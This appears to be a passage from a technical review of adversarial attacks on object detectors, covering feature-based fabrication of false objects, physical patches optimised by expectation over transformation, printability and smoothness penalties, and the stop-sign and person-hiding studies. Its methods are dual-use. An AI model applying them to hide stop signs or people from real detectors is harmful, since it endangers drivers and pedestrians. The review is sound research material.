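Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Object-fabrication Targeted Attack for Object Detection*, did this by changing the detector's internal features. They started with a "guide image" that contained the desired object, say a dog, and recorded the features it produced in an inner layer. Then they adjusted the victim image until its own features resembled those of the guide. The loss is

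L = (1/HW) · Σᵢ |wᵢ · (vᵢ(x′) − vᵢ(g))|²

where vᵢ is the i-th feature map (one grid of feature values), x′ is the altered image, g is the guide image, and H and W are the height and width of the map. The weights wᵢ emphasise features that raise the score for "dog" and positions where the guide image produces a strong response. Since the loss compares the maps position by position, the false dog should appear where the real one is in the guide image.

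Zhang and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO images with eight target classes, using a confidence threshold of 0.5. The success rate is the share of attempts in which the detector reported the target class.

| Largest change per pixel value | Success on Faster R-CNN (%) | Success on YOLOv5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0.8 | 48.3 |
| 8/255 | 8.0 | 96.1 |
| 12/255 | 26.6 | 99.6 |
| 16/255 | 42.1 | 99.8 |
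| 20/255 | 51.0 | 99.9 |

For comparison, they adapted TOG to raise the objectness and the score of the chosen class together. At 16/255 it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts on Faster R-CNN but only 0.2% on YOLOv5. They suggest that raising the two scores required conflicting changes to the image on YOLOv5, where one output layer produces both. If they had tried only the adapted TOG, YOLOv5 would have looked almost immune, so a very low success rate can reflect a poor choice of loss.

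Most of the gain on YOLOv5 came from attacking the features, and less from how they were weighted. With all features weighted equally, the attack still succeeded in 90.9% of attempts at 8/255.

Against Faster R-CNN, the success rate at 16/255 was 90.5% on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, more than twice the rate on COCO. Zhang and colleagues also computed universal patterns and applied them to 200 new images from each collection. Against YOLOv5, these patterns succeeded in 78.8% of attempts on COCO and 97.4% on BDD100K. Against Faster R-CNN, they succeeded in 42.6% on COCO and 89.3% on BDD100K. With the contrast turned up, the patterns show rough outlines of the target objects, which fits the finding of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations can contain real information about a class.

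Attackers can also generate a whole object that looks harmless to people. *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models* (2020) used two existing image generators, one trained on CIFAR-10 pictures and the other on logos, to produce images that traffic-sign detectors wrongly report as signs. The targets were two versions of Faster R-CNN and one SSD model. The method sets no limit on pixel changes because there is no original picture to preserve. To a person, the images look like any other output of the generator. Between 16% and 64% of them also fooled a detector other than the one they were made for.

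### Is creating an object easier than hiding one?

A false detection is easier to cause when the attacker does not mind where it appears, because any of the detector's many candidates will do. Suppose a perturbation method has a 0.1% chance of pushing any given background candidate over the threshold, and that the candidates are independent. YOLOv3 has 10,647 candidates, so the chance that at least one crosses is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁶⁴⁷, or more than 99.99%. If the false box must be centred in a particular block of three by three cells in one grid, only 27 candidates qualify, and the chance drops to 2.7%. Requiring a particular class reduces it further.

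These percentages are only illustrative, because real candidates are not independent and a good attack can concentrate on the ones it needs. An ℓ∞ limit also helps an attacker who wants many false objects, because it limits each pixel separately, so changing one part of the image doesn't reduce how much the attacker can change the rest. An ℓ2 limit instead restricts the total change across the image.

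Several studies have run both kinds of attack on the same detectors. The table gives the mAP that remained after each attack, so a lower number means more damage. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary SSD detectors as a baseline for a more robust design. *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers* (Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve detectors, mostly transformer-based, and the table includes four of them.

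| Study | Detector and images | No attack | Hiding | Creation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | YOLOv3, Pascal VOC | 83.43 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Chow and colleagues | YOLOv3, COCO | 54.16 | 0.41 | 1.46 |
| Chow and colleagues | SSD-300, Pascal VOC | 76.11 | 5.54 | 0.57 |
| Chow and colleagues | Faster R-CNN, Pascal VOC | 67.37 | 0.14 | 1.24 |
| Lébé and colleagues | SSD, road scenes | 79.8 | 32.7 | 21.1 |
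| Lébé and colleagues | SSD, airport runways | 95.1 | 16.0 | 4.3 |
| Yahn and colleagues | DETR, COCO | 42.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Yahn and colleagues | Deformable DETR, COCO | 44.5 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| Yahn and colleagues | AlignDETR, COCO | 51.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Yahn and colleagues | EVA, COCO | 62.1 | 4.1 | 8.7 |

Neither creating false objects nor hiding real ones is consistently more damaging. Creation did more damage to SSD in both studies that tested it with the simpler loss, while hiding did more damage to eleven of the twelve detectors in the study by Yahn and colleagues. The result also depends on the loss. The original TOG paper used a creation loss that pushed the image away from everything the detector had first reported, including real objects. Hiding did more damage in four of five tests with that loss, while creation did more damage in four of six with the objectness loss in the follow-up.

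Readers cannot tell from mAP alone whether the detector missed real objects or reported false ones. On the runway images, for example, the creation attack reduced mAP to 4.3. The detector may have missed nearly every runway, or it may have found them all but reported about 22 false boxes for each real one, which would be a very different failure for a pilot. If the false boxes were spread evenly through the ranking, the second case would give a precision of 1/23, or 4.3%, at every level of recall.

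Making a detector report an object of a chosen class seems harder than hiding objects on at least one detector. With changes of about 8/255, Chow and colleagues removed nearly all of Faster R-CNN's correct detections, whereas Zhang and colleagues made it report a chosen object in only 8% of attempts. The two studies used different images and different versions of the model, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On YOLOv5, Zhang and colleagues' attack succeeded 96.1% of the time, so hiding could be only slightly easier there.

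### Transformer and open-vocabulary detectors

Newer detectors are more accurate but still not resistant to these attacks. To create objects, Yahn and colleagues took all of a detector's predictions, including those far below the threshold, and used them as the "correct answer" with every score set to 1. They then altered the image in ten steps to bring the detector's output closer to that answer, changing each value by at most 0.031. Under this attack, the highest mAP among the twelve detectors was 11.3. The largest model, EVA, which has more than a billion parameters, fell from 62.1 to 8.7.

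Creation attacks may affect DETR-type models less than hiding attacks do because these models have a small, fixed set of object queries, which limits the number of false boxes. The results do not include a test of this explanation or a count of false boxes per image.

One failed attack gives an idea of how false boxes can arise. Yahn and colleagues' general attack learns where in the image to concentrate its changes. In one photograph, it concentrated them on a distant person at the edge and failed to disturb the main subject, but the detector reported many false objects around the distant person.

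*Corrupting Attention* (2026) does still more damage by targeting the attention mechanism inside the detector. It cut the mAP of DETR from 42.1 to 0.97 and that of DINO with a Swin-L network from 56.8 to 1.44, compared with 4.1 and 7.3 under the general attack by Yahn and colleagues. The attack is designed to disrupt detection overall, so these figures confirm that recent detectors are vulnerable but don't measure how often they report objects that are not there.

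There is less evidence on open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever object a user names in words. *Backdoor Attacks on Open Vocabulary Object Detectors via Multi-Modal Prompt Tuning* (2025) describes a way to make such a detector report a non-existent object wherever a small trigger appears in the image. To plant this backdoor, the attacker has to tamper with the model while somebody is adapting it to a new task, so an attacker who can only alter the images later would need a different method.

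### What the attacker needs

All of these digital results depend on access to the image between the camera and the detector. Even with that access, the attacker has to intervene at the right point, because a routine step such as resizing the image can undo part of the attack. Chow and colleagues computed general attacks on YOLOv3 for an input of 416 by 416 pixels, which reduced its mAP from the normal 83 to 0.56. When they resized the attacked images, the mAP recovered, but only to 14.93 at 384 by 384 pixels and 25.26 at 352 by 352.

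Some of the allowed changes are also too small for an ordinary image file to store. For the runway tests, Lébé and colleagues set an ℓ2 limit of 1.0 on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Spread evenly, a change of that size shifts each color value by about 0.14 of a brightness step, which would be lost when the file rounds the values to whole numbers. An attacker would have to concentrate the changes on fewer pixels or alter the values after the computer has loaded the image.

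Attacks on live video also face a time limit. Chow and colleagues' creation attack on YOLOv3 took 0.93 seconds per image on a desktop graphics card, while the detector needed 0.03 seconds, and Daedalus took more than 20 minutes. For a live stream, an attacker would therefore probably use a universal pattern prepared in advance, like those of Shapira and Zhang, which takes almost no time to add to a frame.

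An attacker who controls the image stream could also replace whole frames or paste in a picture of a real tank, but with a faint perturbation, a person who checks the footage sees nothing unusual. An attacker without access to the stream has to change the scene in front of the camera.

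## Do ordinary changes in an image cause false detections too?

Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them. Boxes can appear, vanish or change labels when the camera moves slightly, night falls or an unfamiliar object comes into view. Many studies of these errors report only a drop in mAP, which doesn't distinguish false boxes from missed objects, so the few that count false boxes are more useful here.

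### Shifts of a single pixel

Moving an image by one pixel can change how a network classifies it, even though the change makes no difference to a person. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested six classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel, some networks' predictions changed for almost 30% of the images. When they instead shifted an ordinary crop of the photograph, which is closer to normal use, the predictions of three networks changed for 6% to 7% of the images.

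The main cause is subsampling, the step in which a network keeps only some of the positions in a grid of features. If a filter responds only when a wheel is exactly in the centre of its view, and the next layer keeps only the even-numbered positions, the response to a wheel centred on an odd-numbered pixel is lost. Networks repeat this step several times. In one of the tested models, the remaining positions are 60 pixels apart, so only one in 60² = 3,600 possible shifts should leave the features exactly the same. Training on randomly shifted crops helps, but mainly for images that resemble the training photographs.

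Shifting an image by a pixel can also change what a detector finds. Manfredi and Wang (2020), in *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection*, placed each COCO image at four positions one pixel apart, then searched for the combinations of positions that gave the highest and lowest average precision at an IoU cut-off of 0.5. Faster R-CNN scored 59.0 on the unshifted images, 62.1 with the best positions and 55.7 with the worst, a gap of 6.4 points between best and worst. The gap was 5.1 points for RetinaNet and 8.1 for CenterNet, both one-stage detectors. The unshifted score is near the middle of the range, so a typical shift has little effect on overall accuracy but changes which objects the detector gets right.

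These scores don't separate false positives from misses, and some errors are both. In one example, RetinaNet labels the same animal an elephant in one version of the picture and a cow in the other. If the animal is an elephant, the second version has both a missed elephant and a false detection of a cow.

Blurring the features slightly before subsampling narrowed Faster R-CNN's gap from 6.4 to 4.6 points. Newer architectures still have the problem. In *Alias-Free ViT*, Michaeli and Soudry (2025) describe vision transformers as more sensitive to small shifts than standard convolutional networks. That comparison concerns classifiers, however, and the size of the effect on 2026 detectors is uncertain.

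### Video frames that look alike

Neighbouring video frames combine small shifts with slight changes in lighting, pose and focus. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) paired each of 1,109 video frames with up to 20 neighbours from within about 0.3 seconds. Human reviewers removed any neighbour that looked noticeably different, and the researchers then picked the one on which the detector did worst. On these frames, three detectors lost between 12.5 and 15.7 points of mAP. One detector recognised a fox in the original frame but called it a sheep in a nearly identical one.

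Picking the worst of 20 frames makes the errors look more common than they are. If a detector failed on 1% of frames, independently, 18% of 20-frame groups would contain at least one failure. Neighbouring frames are not independent, so this is only a rough guide, but the loss on a randomly chosen neighbour must be smaller than the figures above.

Scores close to the confidence threshold explain much of this flicker. *Albireo* (2026), which proposes a faster way to run detectors on video, describes how a visible object's score can fall below the threshold in the next frame because of blur, a change in lighting or partial occlusion. A background box's score can also rise above the threshold. The background candidate from the first section has a score of 0.20, and the threshold is 0.30. If its log-odds vary from frame to frame with a standard deviation of 0.3, they would rise by the required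 0.54, or 1.8 standard deviations, in about 3.6% of frames. At 25 frames a second, that spot would produce a false box about once a second. A candidate with a score of 0.01 would almost never cross the threshold.

Tracking software can smooth out flicker by filling in missed detections, but this can also create false positives. *Albireo* keeps a box that recently had high confidence for up to two processed frames after the detector loses it. Keeping it for five or eight frames made accuracy worse, because old boxes stayed on screen after they had stopped being correct.

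The opposite remedy is to ignore an object until it has appeared in several frames. This removes brief false alarms but not those that a fixed feature of the scene keeps causing. In *Performance Optimization of YOLO-FEDER FusionNet for Robust Drone Detection* (2025), many of the false drone detections from two fixed cameras recurred at the same places in the background.

### Objects in unexpected surroundings

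A detector uses information from a larger area than the box it draws, so one object can affect the label of another. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut objects out of COCO photographs, pasted them into other photographs and moved them across the scene step by step. A detector sometimes missed an elephant pasted into a living room, and in one position labelled it a chair. Objects elsewhere in the room disappeared or changed class. When the researchers pasted a bear into another picture, a strong version of Faster R-CNN also falsely detected a kite, a knife or a mobile phone, depending on where the bear was.

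For 29 images, the researchers compared the detector's boxes for the rest of the scene before and after the paste. At 20.6% of the positions where the object was pasted, the two sets matched poorly, scoring below 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Much of this was because the pasted object covered something. Where it did not touch any of the original boxes, the share was 4.5%. The score falls when an original box disappears or a new one appears, so these percentages also mix misses with false positives.

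Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several causes. They tested one of them on a partly hidden cat that YOLOv3 had labelled a zebra. Blacking out everything outside the box did not change the label. When they also blacked out the pixels inside the box that did not belong to the cat, the label became "cat". Filling the area outside the box with random noise then changed the label to "dog". Non-maximum suppression may spread the effect further. If the pasted object hides object A, the detector may now keep a box that overlapped A and that it used to discard as a duplicate. The unnatural edges of the cut-out may also make the detector do worse than it would with a real elephant.

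In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) repeated this kind of test on current detectors and counted the two kinds of error separately, at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25. In one experiment, they used photographs with a single labelled object and replaced each background with a natural scene from another collection.

| Detector | Change in misses per image (%) | Change in false positives per image (%) |
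|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | +90.2 | −60.8 |
| D-FINE (transformer) | +151.5 | −33.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | +227.1 | −41.8 |
| RF-DETR (transformer) | +183.9 | −53.2 |
| YOLO26 | +158.6 | −47.8 |

The fall in false positives is partly a result of the test's design, because Zlotnikov and colleagues used only new backgrounds with no detectable objects. Two of their other tests measure false positives more fairly. When they rotated an object within its original scene, misses rose by 93.5% on average and false positives by 6.1%. They also sorted the objects in unedited COCO photographs by how often each class occurs in that type of scene. The detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least likely scenes than in the middle group, while false positives were higher by 8.3% for Faster R-CNN, 6.5% for RF-DETR and 1.4% for YOLO26. Unusual surroundings therefore seem to cause many more misses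 than false positives.

On the least likely backgrounds, the share of objects with any well-placed candidate box, however low its confidence, fell by 22.5%. Where such a box remained, its score fell by only 3.3% on average. Scores near the threshold therefore do not explain most of these misses, and lowering the threshold would recover only some of the lost objects.

Retraining a YOLO model with about 11,000 manipulated images reduced misses on ordinary photographs by 8.9% to 21.1%, depending on the type of manipulation. It also increased the number of boxes by 22% to 36%. Unless the original model's misses outnumbered its boxes, some of the additional boxes must have been false.

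### Noise, blur and weather

Bad weather and poor image quality are examples of distribution shift, since most training pictures are clear. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) tested detectors on images damaged in 15 ways, each at five strengths, including sensor noise, motion blur, artificial snow and JPEG compression. On COCO, most detectors kept 50% to 57% of their average precision, and the best kept 65%. Faster R-CNN kept 60% on Pascal VOC but only 33% on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with many small objects.

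Real weather did less harm in their tests. A Faster R-CNN trained on driving images from clear days kept 99% of its average precision in rain and 85% in snow, though many of the "rainy" images showed only wet roads. A model trained on daytime images kept 72% at night.

How much the pixels changed was a poor guide to the damage. Fog changes the whole picture but largely preserves small details, whereas one type of noise alters only a few pixels and does much more harm. This suggests that detectors rely heavily on local texture. Michaelis and colleagues repainted the training images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. In support of the texture explanation, adding these pictures to the normal training set raised Faster R-CNN's average precision on damaged COCO images from 18.2 to 20.4, though it lowered precision on clean ones from 36.3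 to 34.6.

Current detectors still have this weakness. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) tested YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLO11 and RT-DETR on damaged COCO images, and all four lost accuracy steadily as the damage increased. On the surveillance footage in *OD-VIRAT* (2025), the original DETR's mAP fell below 10% under the strongest noise and blur.

It is hard to say how much detectors have improved since 2019, because "level 3" damage differs between studies. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) measured the actual strength of 59 kinds of damage from three sets of tools in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. At level 1, Gaussian blur from one set leaves the picture unchanged, while Gaussian blur from another measurably alters it. They also evaluated detectors with a confidence threshold of 0.001, so their results do not show how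 many false alarms to expect at a normal threshold.

A test on real weather found larger losses than the 2019 test. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime driving scenes and tested them on photographs from a different collection. At night, mAP fell by an average of 53.6%. DETR lost 3.0% in fog, 24.4% in snow, 35.4% in rain and 62.9% at night. Different cameras and roads may account for some of these losses, though the small drop in fog suggests that the change of collection alone did little harm to DETR.

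Developers can train a detector for conditions they expect. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) trained YOLO11 to find drones, varying the share of foggy images in the training data. Models trained only on clear images did worst in fog, and most of the improvement came from including any foggy images at all. Such training helps less in conditions that developers didn't think to include.

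### Unmodified photographs with confident false detections

Some ordinary photographs reliably produce false detections. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) searched for them by running EfficientDet-D7, a strong one-stage detector at the time, on about 1.9 million labelled photographs. They kept images in which a detection with confidence above 0.8 matched no object or had the wrong class. They did not look for missed objects. Human reviewers then checked the 43,860 selected images and removed those with incorrect labels or with blurred, hidden or otherwise unclear objects. In the remaining 7,934, the detector had mistaken a shark for an airplane, a coin for a clock and a moth for an umbrella.

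EfficientDet-D7 scored 53.4 mAP on COCO and 13.6 on these photographs. Six other detectors also did worse, although Lau and colleagues had not used them to choose the images. YOLOv3, for example, fell from 33.0 to 10.0. Many of the errors involved objects outside COCO's 80 classes. When the researchers stopped counting detections on those objects as false, EfficientDet-D7's score rose to 26.6, recovering about a third of the loss.

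One cause is gaps in the training data. COCO has no "fish" class and therefore few underwater pictures, so a detector trained on it has few examples that teach it to report nothing when shown a shark. Another cause is that detectors rely on texture. Lau and colleagues swapped patches inside the detected boxes until the objects were barely recognisable by shape, but the detector's confidence usually fell only modestly, and it still labelled the shark an "airplane".

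Lau and colleagues also found that replacing the background hardly changed the scores, which seems to contradict the evidence that context matters. The results of Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest an explanation: a new background can stop a box from forming, but has little effect on the score if the box does form. Lau and colleagues measured the change in score by matching boxes before and after the replacement, which is a better way to detect changes in score than missing boxes. The surroundings also did not prevent the false detections, since the detector reported an airplane under water.

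Open-vocabulary detectors can also produce many false alarms in unfamiliar places. *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on pictures taken under forest trees. On images with no people, at a threshold of 0.25, GLIP detected about 21 people per image. OmDet-Turbo detected at least one person in 43% of images, GroundingDINO in 27% and OWLv2 in none.

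On the full test set, all four models had similar average precision for people, between 54.3 and 58.0. A buyer who compared only those scores would not have noticed the large difference in false alarms when all four were set to a confidence threshold of 0.25. The models may not use the same confidence scale, so a higher threshold might make GLIP usable. Further training on forest images reduced the false alarms.

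### Typical errors and worst cases

An attack searches for an input that makes the detector fail, so its success rate can be very different from the detector's failure rate on ordinary images. Lau and colleagues selected 7,934 photographs on which EfficientDet-D7 made a confident error, about 0.4% of the collection they searched. Because the photographs were chosen for those errors, the detector's poor score on them is weak evidence of how it would perform on other ordinary photographs. The 0.4% is not an exact error rate, because the reviewers discarded unclear images on which the detector may also have been wrong.

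Protection against attacks does not guarantee better results on ordinary images, even though errors under random noise are related to the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Shankar and colleagues used groups of similar video frames to test a classifier trained to resist small adversarial changes. On the worst frame in each group, it was right 43.2% of the time, compared with 43.8% for a smaller model with ordinary training.

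The two kinds of error also have different consequences for an operator. Suppose a camera delivers 10,000 images a day and the detector produces 0.1 false positives per image, or 1,000 a day. If an attacker alters 50 images and succeeds in 96% of them, that adds 48 false detections. The daily total rises by only about 5%, but the attacker has chosen when those 48 appear and perhaps what they seem to show. An operator therefore can't conclude from a low false alarm rate in normal use that an attack would fail, or use an attack's success in a laboratory to predict how many false alarms to expect on a day without attacks.

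A typical rate also applies only to the conditions in the test. DETR's average loss over the four conditions in the study by Mahin and colleagues was 31%, but a patrol that works only at night would face the 63% loss. An opponent can exploit this without computing a perturbation, by waiting for darkness or, as Lau and colleagues point out, by using ordinary images already known to cause errors.

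## How are attacks made to survive printing and photographing?

An attacker who cannot alter the image stream has to put the pattern on a real object for the camera to record. The printer changes the colours, the light varies, the lens blurs fine detail, and the camera may compress and resize the picture before the detector receives it. The attacker usually doesn't control the camera's distance or angle either.

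### Why faint patterns disappear

Faint patterns can survive printing and photographing when conditions are easy. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran the photos through the classifier they had attacked. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 steps out of 255 and made no allowance for the printer or the camera, yet the classifier still got a large fraction of the pictures wrong. However, this test was easier than attacking a detector on a moving car, because the phone pointed almost straight at the page and software used codes printed in the corners to straighten each picture and restore its original size.

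Distance alone can remove most of a fine pattern. Suppose a printed sign fills 200 by 200 pixels in a close photograph, and the attack makes each pixel 8 brightness levels lighter or darker. From four times as far away, the sign fills only 50 by 50 pixels, so each camera pixel averages 16 pixels of the pattern. If neighbouring changes are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the typical change falls from 8 levels to 8/√16 = 2. A pattern made of blocks 20 pixels wide would lose much less, because each block is still 5 pixels wide at that distance.

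In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) found that resizing an image disrupted faint perturbations much more than strong patterns. They halved the resolution of attacked images and then restored it. Faster R-CNN had missed the target in all ten images that each carried a faint perturbation computed for that image alone, but it found all ten targets after the resizing. With a strong pattern computed to work in many views, it found the target in only 1 of 110 images before resizing and 8 of 110 after. The researchers suspect that faint perturbations depend on many tiny numerical effects adding up, while strong ones contain shapes that the detector recognises. Physical attacks therefore nearly always use patterns that people can see.

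### Optimising over many views

The standard method is Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed for classifiers. The attacker optimises the pattern for the average of many simulated photographs, choosing the altered object x′ that maximises

E[ln P(y | t(x′))] − λ · E[d(t(x′), t(x))]

Here x is the original object, x′ is the altered version, and t is a random transformation, such as a rotation or a change in size or brightness. E is the average over the transformations the attacker wants to allow for. P(y | t(x′)) is the probability that the model gives the attacker's chosen label y to the altered object after the transformation. The function d measures how different the original and altered versions look, and λ sets how much that difference counts.

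At each step, the attacker draws a new sample of transformations and follows their average gradient, because nobody can compute the average over every possible view. A change that helps in one view and hurts in another tends to cancel out. The remaining pattern works reasonably well in most of the simulated views, though perhaps not perfectly in any.

Athalye and colleagues used EOT to colour 3D-printed objects so that a classifier would label a turtle a rifle and a baseball an espresso. They photographed each object 100 times from different sides. The classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in 82% of its photographs and correctly in 2%. It labelled the baseball an espresso in 59% and correctly in 10%. It labelled unaltered prints correctly every time.

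EOT gives no guarantee outside the simulated range. For the turtle, the farthest simulated camera was only 20% farther away than the nearest, so the result provides little evidence about the effect of distance. Simulating a wider range generally requires a stronger pattern, which people are more likely to notice.

Attackers of detectors keep the averaging but replace the classifier's score with a loss on candidate boxes. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, hid stop signs from YOLOv2 by lowering the highest stop-sign score among its 19 × 19 × 5 = 1,805 candidates. Their early patterns failed when the sign moved to another part of the image, where different grid cells predicted its box. They solved this by placing the sign at random positions and angles during the optimisation.

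### Printable colours and smooth patterns

A computer can calculate colours that no printer can make, or even colours that no image can contain. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, found that the published method for DPatch, the digital patch attack described earlier, let pixel values go outside the valid range. In their tests on YOLOv3, with a confidence threshold of 0.5, DPatch cut mAP from 40.9 to 4.9 with these impossible colours, but only to 26.8 when restricted to valid ones. The second test was also harder because the patch changed position, size and brightness, but Lee and Kolter found the valid version only marginally more effective than a random image.

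Attackers discourage unprintable colours by adding a penalty, the non-printability score. In the version that Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, in *The Translucent Patch*, use, it is

NPS = Σₚ min꜀ |p − c|

where p is a colour in the pattern and c is a colour that the printer can make. For each colour in the pattern, the formula finds the closest printable one and adds the distance between them. If the pattern contains pure green, (0, 1, 0), and the closest printable colour is (0.1, 0.8, 0.2), the penalty is √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04) = 0.3. Athalye and colleagues instead treated printing errors as another random transformation, which also works when the errors differ from one print to the next.

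Another penalty, total variation, makes the pattern smoother by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels:

TV = Σᵢⱼ (|δᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − δᵢ,ⱼ| + |δᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − δᵢ,ⱼ|)

where δᵢ,ⱼ is the value of the pattern at row i and column j. A four-by-four checkerboard of zeros and ones scores 24, because all 24 pairs of neighbours differ. A square of the same size with one black half and one white half scores only 4. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the attack loss and both penalties.

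In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) reconstructed real scenes in 3D from photographs, attached a computed patch to an object and rendered the scene from many viewpoints. To check the renderings, they also printed patches for seven real objects, including a stop sign and a laptop. A classifier gave the attacker's chosen label in 45.3% of the photographs of the patched objects and 46.0% of the matching renderings.

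In one comparison of methods, patches optimised without expectation over transformation (EOT) almost never worked away from the original viewpoint. Simulating small changes during optimisation helped a little, and simulating large ones helped much more, but increasing them further brought no consistent gain. Nearly all the benefit came from geometric changes such as rotation, scaling and perspective. Patches optimised only for blur, noise and compression had close to zero success at most distances and angles.

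The two penalties mattered much less. Changing the weight of the printability score had almost no effect on where the patch worked, and more smoothing improved the results only slightly. Yuan and Zhang conclude that these terms mainly affect how the patch looks and how easily it prints. However, they rendered the patches in this comparison without printing them, so unprintable colours could not cause a failure. The printability score may help more when patches are printed.

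Eykholt and colleagues had found smoothing more useful than Yuan and Zhang did, reporting that their attack worked from farther away when smoothing replaced a different penalty that had produced very pixelated patterns. Yuan and Zhang's simulated views already included large changes in size, which make the optimisation less likely to use fine detail. This may explain why an extra smoothness term added so little.

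### The stop-sign dispute

In 2017, researchers disagreed about whether physical attacks threatened object detectors. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued that a car would see an altered sign from so many distances that the attack would fail in most frames. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs using three kinds of attack on a YOLO detector, printed the results on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances.

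| Printed sign | Detected at 0.5 m (%) | Detected at 1.5 m (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65 | 28 |
| One-step attack | 57 | 29 |
| Multi-step attack | 29 | 27 |
| Slower search (L-BFGS) | 34 | 33 |

At 1.5 metres, the detector found altered signs about as often as unaltered ones, but it missed 72% of the unaltered signs, so the test could hardly show an effect. At 0.5 metres, the multi-step attack cut detections by more than half. Lu and colleagues computed each pattern for a single picture, without simulating other distances. Their results are good evidence against that kind of attack, but they leave open whether a pattern designed for many distances would work.

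The same month, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) reported an attack that used black and white stickers on a real stop sign. The classifier gave the sign the attacker's chosen label in every laboratory image and in 84.8% of video frames from a moving car.

In October 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on the photographs and videos from that study (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*). Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The classifier in that study had received only the sign, cropped and resized to 32 by 32 pixels, which removed most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign on its own, and its boxes are never exact, so the pattern's position within the box keeps changing.

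This was a fair objection to treating a classifier as a stand-in for a detector. It did not show that detectors were safe, because Eykholt and colleagues had not designed the stickers to fool a detector. Lu and colleagues acknowledged this, and claimed only that nobody had yet produced a physical object that fooled one.

By December, three of the four researchers, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, had produced a physical attack themselves. They optimised patterns over frames from 12 videos of a camera approaching stop signs, then stuck the printed patterns on a real sign and drove past. *ShapeShifter* (Chen, Cornelius and colleagues, 2018) combined expectation over transformation (EOT) with an attack on all the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes. It altered only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering. Eykholt and colleagues attacked YOLOv2 with a poster covering the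 whole sign and with two rectangular stickers.

The table shows how often the detector failed to report a stop sign in these later tests, all of them outdoors.

| Study and pattern | Detector | Altered sign missed (%) | Plain sign missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, first pattern | Faster R-CNN | 35 | 42 |
| Lu and colleagues, second pattern | Faster R-CNN | 57 | 52 |
| Lu and colleagues, most extreme pattern | Faster R-CNN | 63 | 26 |
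| Chen and colleagues, "person" pattern | Faster R-CNN | 99.8 | 0 |
| Chen and colleagues, "sports ball" pattern | Faster R-CNN | 100 | 0 |
| Eykholt and colleagues, poster | YOLOv2 | 72.5 | Not reported |
| Eykholt and colleagues, stickers | YOLOv2 | 63.5 | Not reported |

Only the most extreme of the three patterns by Lu, Sibai and Fabry had a clear effect. Their plain sign was 20 inches across and the altered one 30, so the plain sign was probably harder to detect, and the table may understate what the patterns did. Chen and colleagues have the strongest evidence, because the detector found a real sign beside the altered one in every frame, but each of their figures comes from one slow drive across a parking lot. Eykholt and colleagues do not report how often the detector missed a plain sign, so readers cannot tell how many of the misses the attack caused.

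The altered signs also produced false positives. Faster R-CNN detected the "person" sign as a person in 190 of 405 frames (47%) and detected nothing there in most of the others. It detected the "sports ball" sign as a ball in 36% of frames. Chen and colleagues admit that part of the "sports ball" pattern looks like a baseball or tennis ball, but they could see nothing resembling a person in the "person" pattern.

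These patterns had to be conspicuous to work. Chen and colleagues photographed their signs indoors from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away. The detector gave the chosen label to the strong "person" pattern at 87% of the positions, but to a fainter version at only 13%. None of the strong patterns worked at 60 degrees, an angle the researchers had not simulated.

Lu and colleagues were therefore right that a pattern made for one view, or for a classifier, tends to fail against a detector. They left open whether a single pattern could fool a detector from many positions. The later signs showed that it can, if the attacker designs it for those positions and doesn't mind that people can see it.

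### Hiding people, and objects the patch does not touch

Stop signs are easy targets because they are flat and rigid. The first attacks on person detectors also used a flat surface. Zolfi and colleagues report that in 2019, Thys and colleagues hid people from YOLOv2 with a pattern printed on a small piece of cardboard. A fair test of this attack needs a blank sheet as a control. Later studies printed patterns on T-shirts. Clothing is harder to use because it folds and stretches as the wearer moves, so the attacker also has to allow for those distortions.

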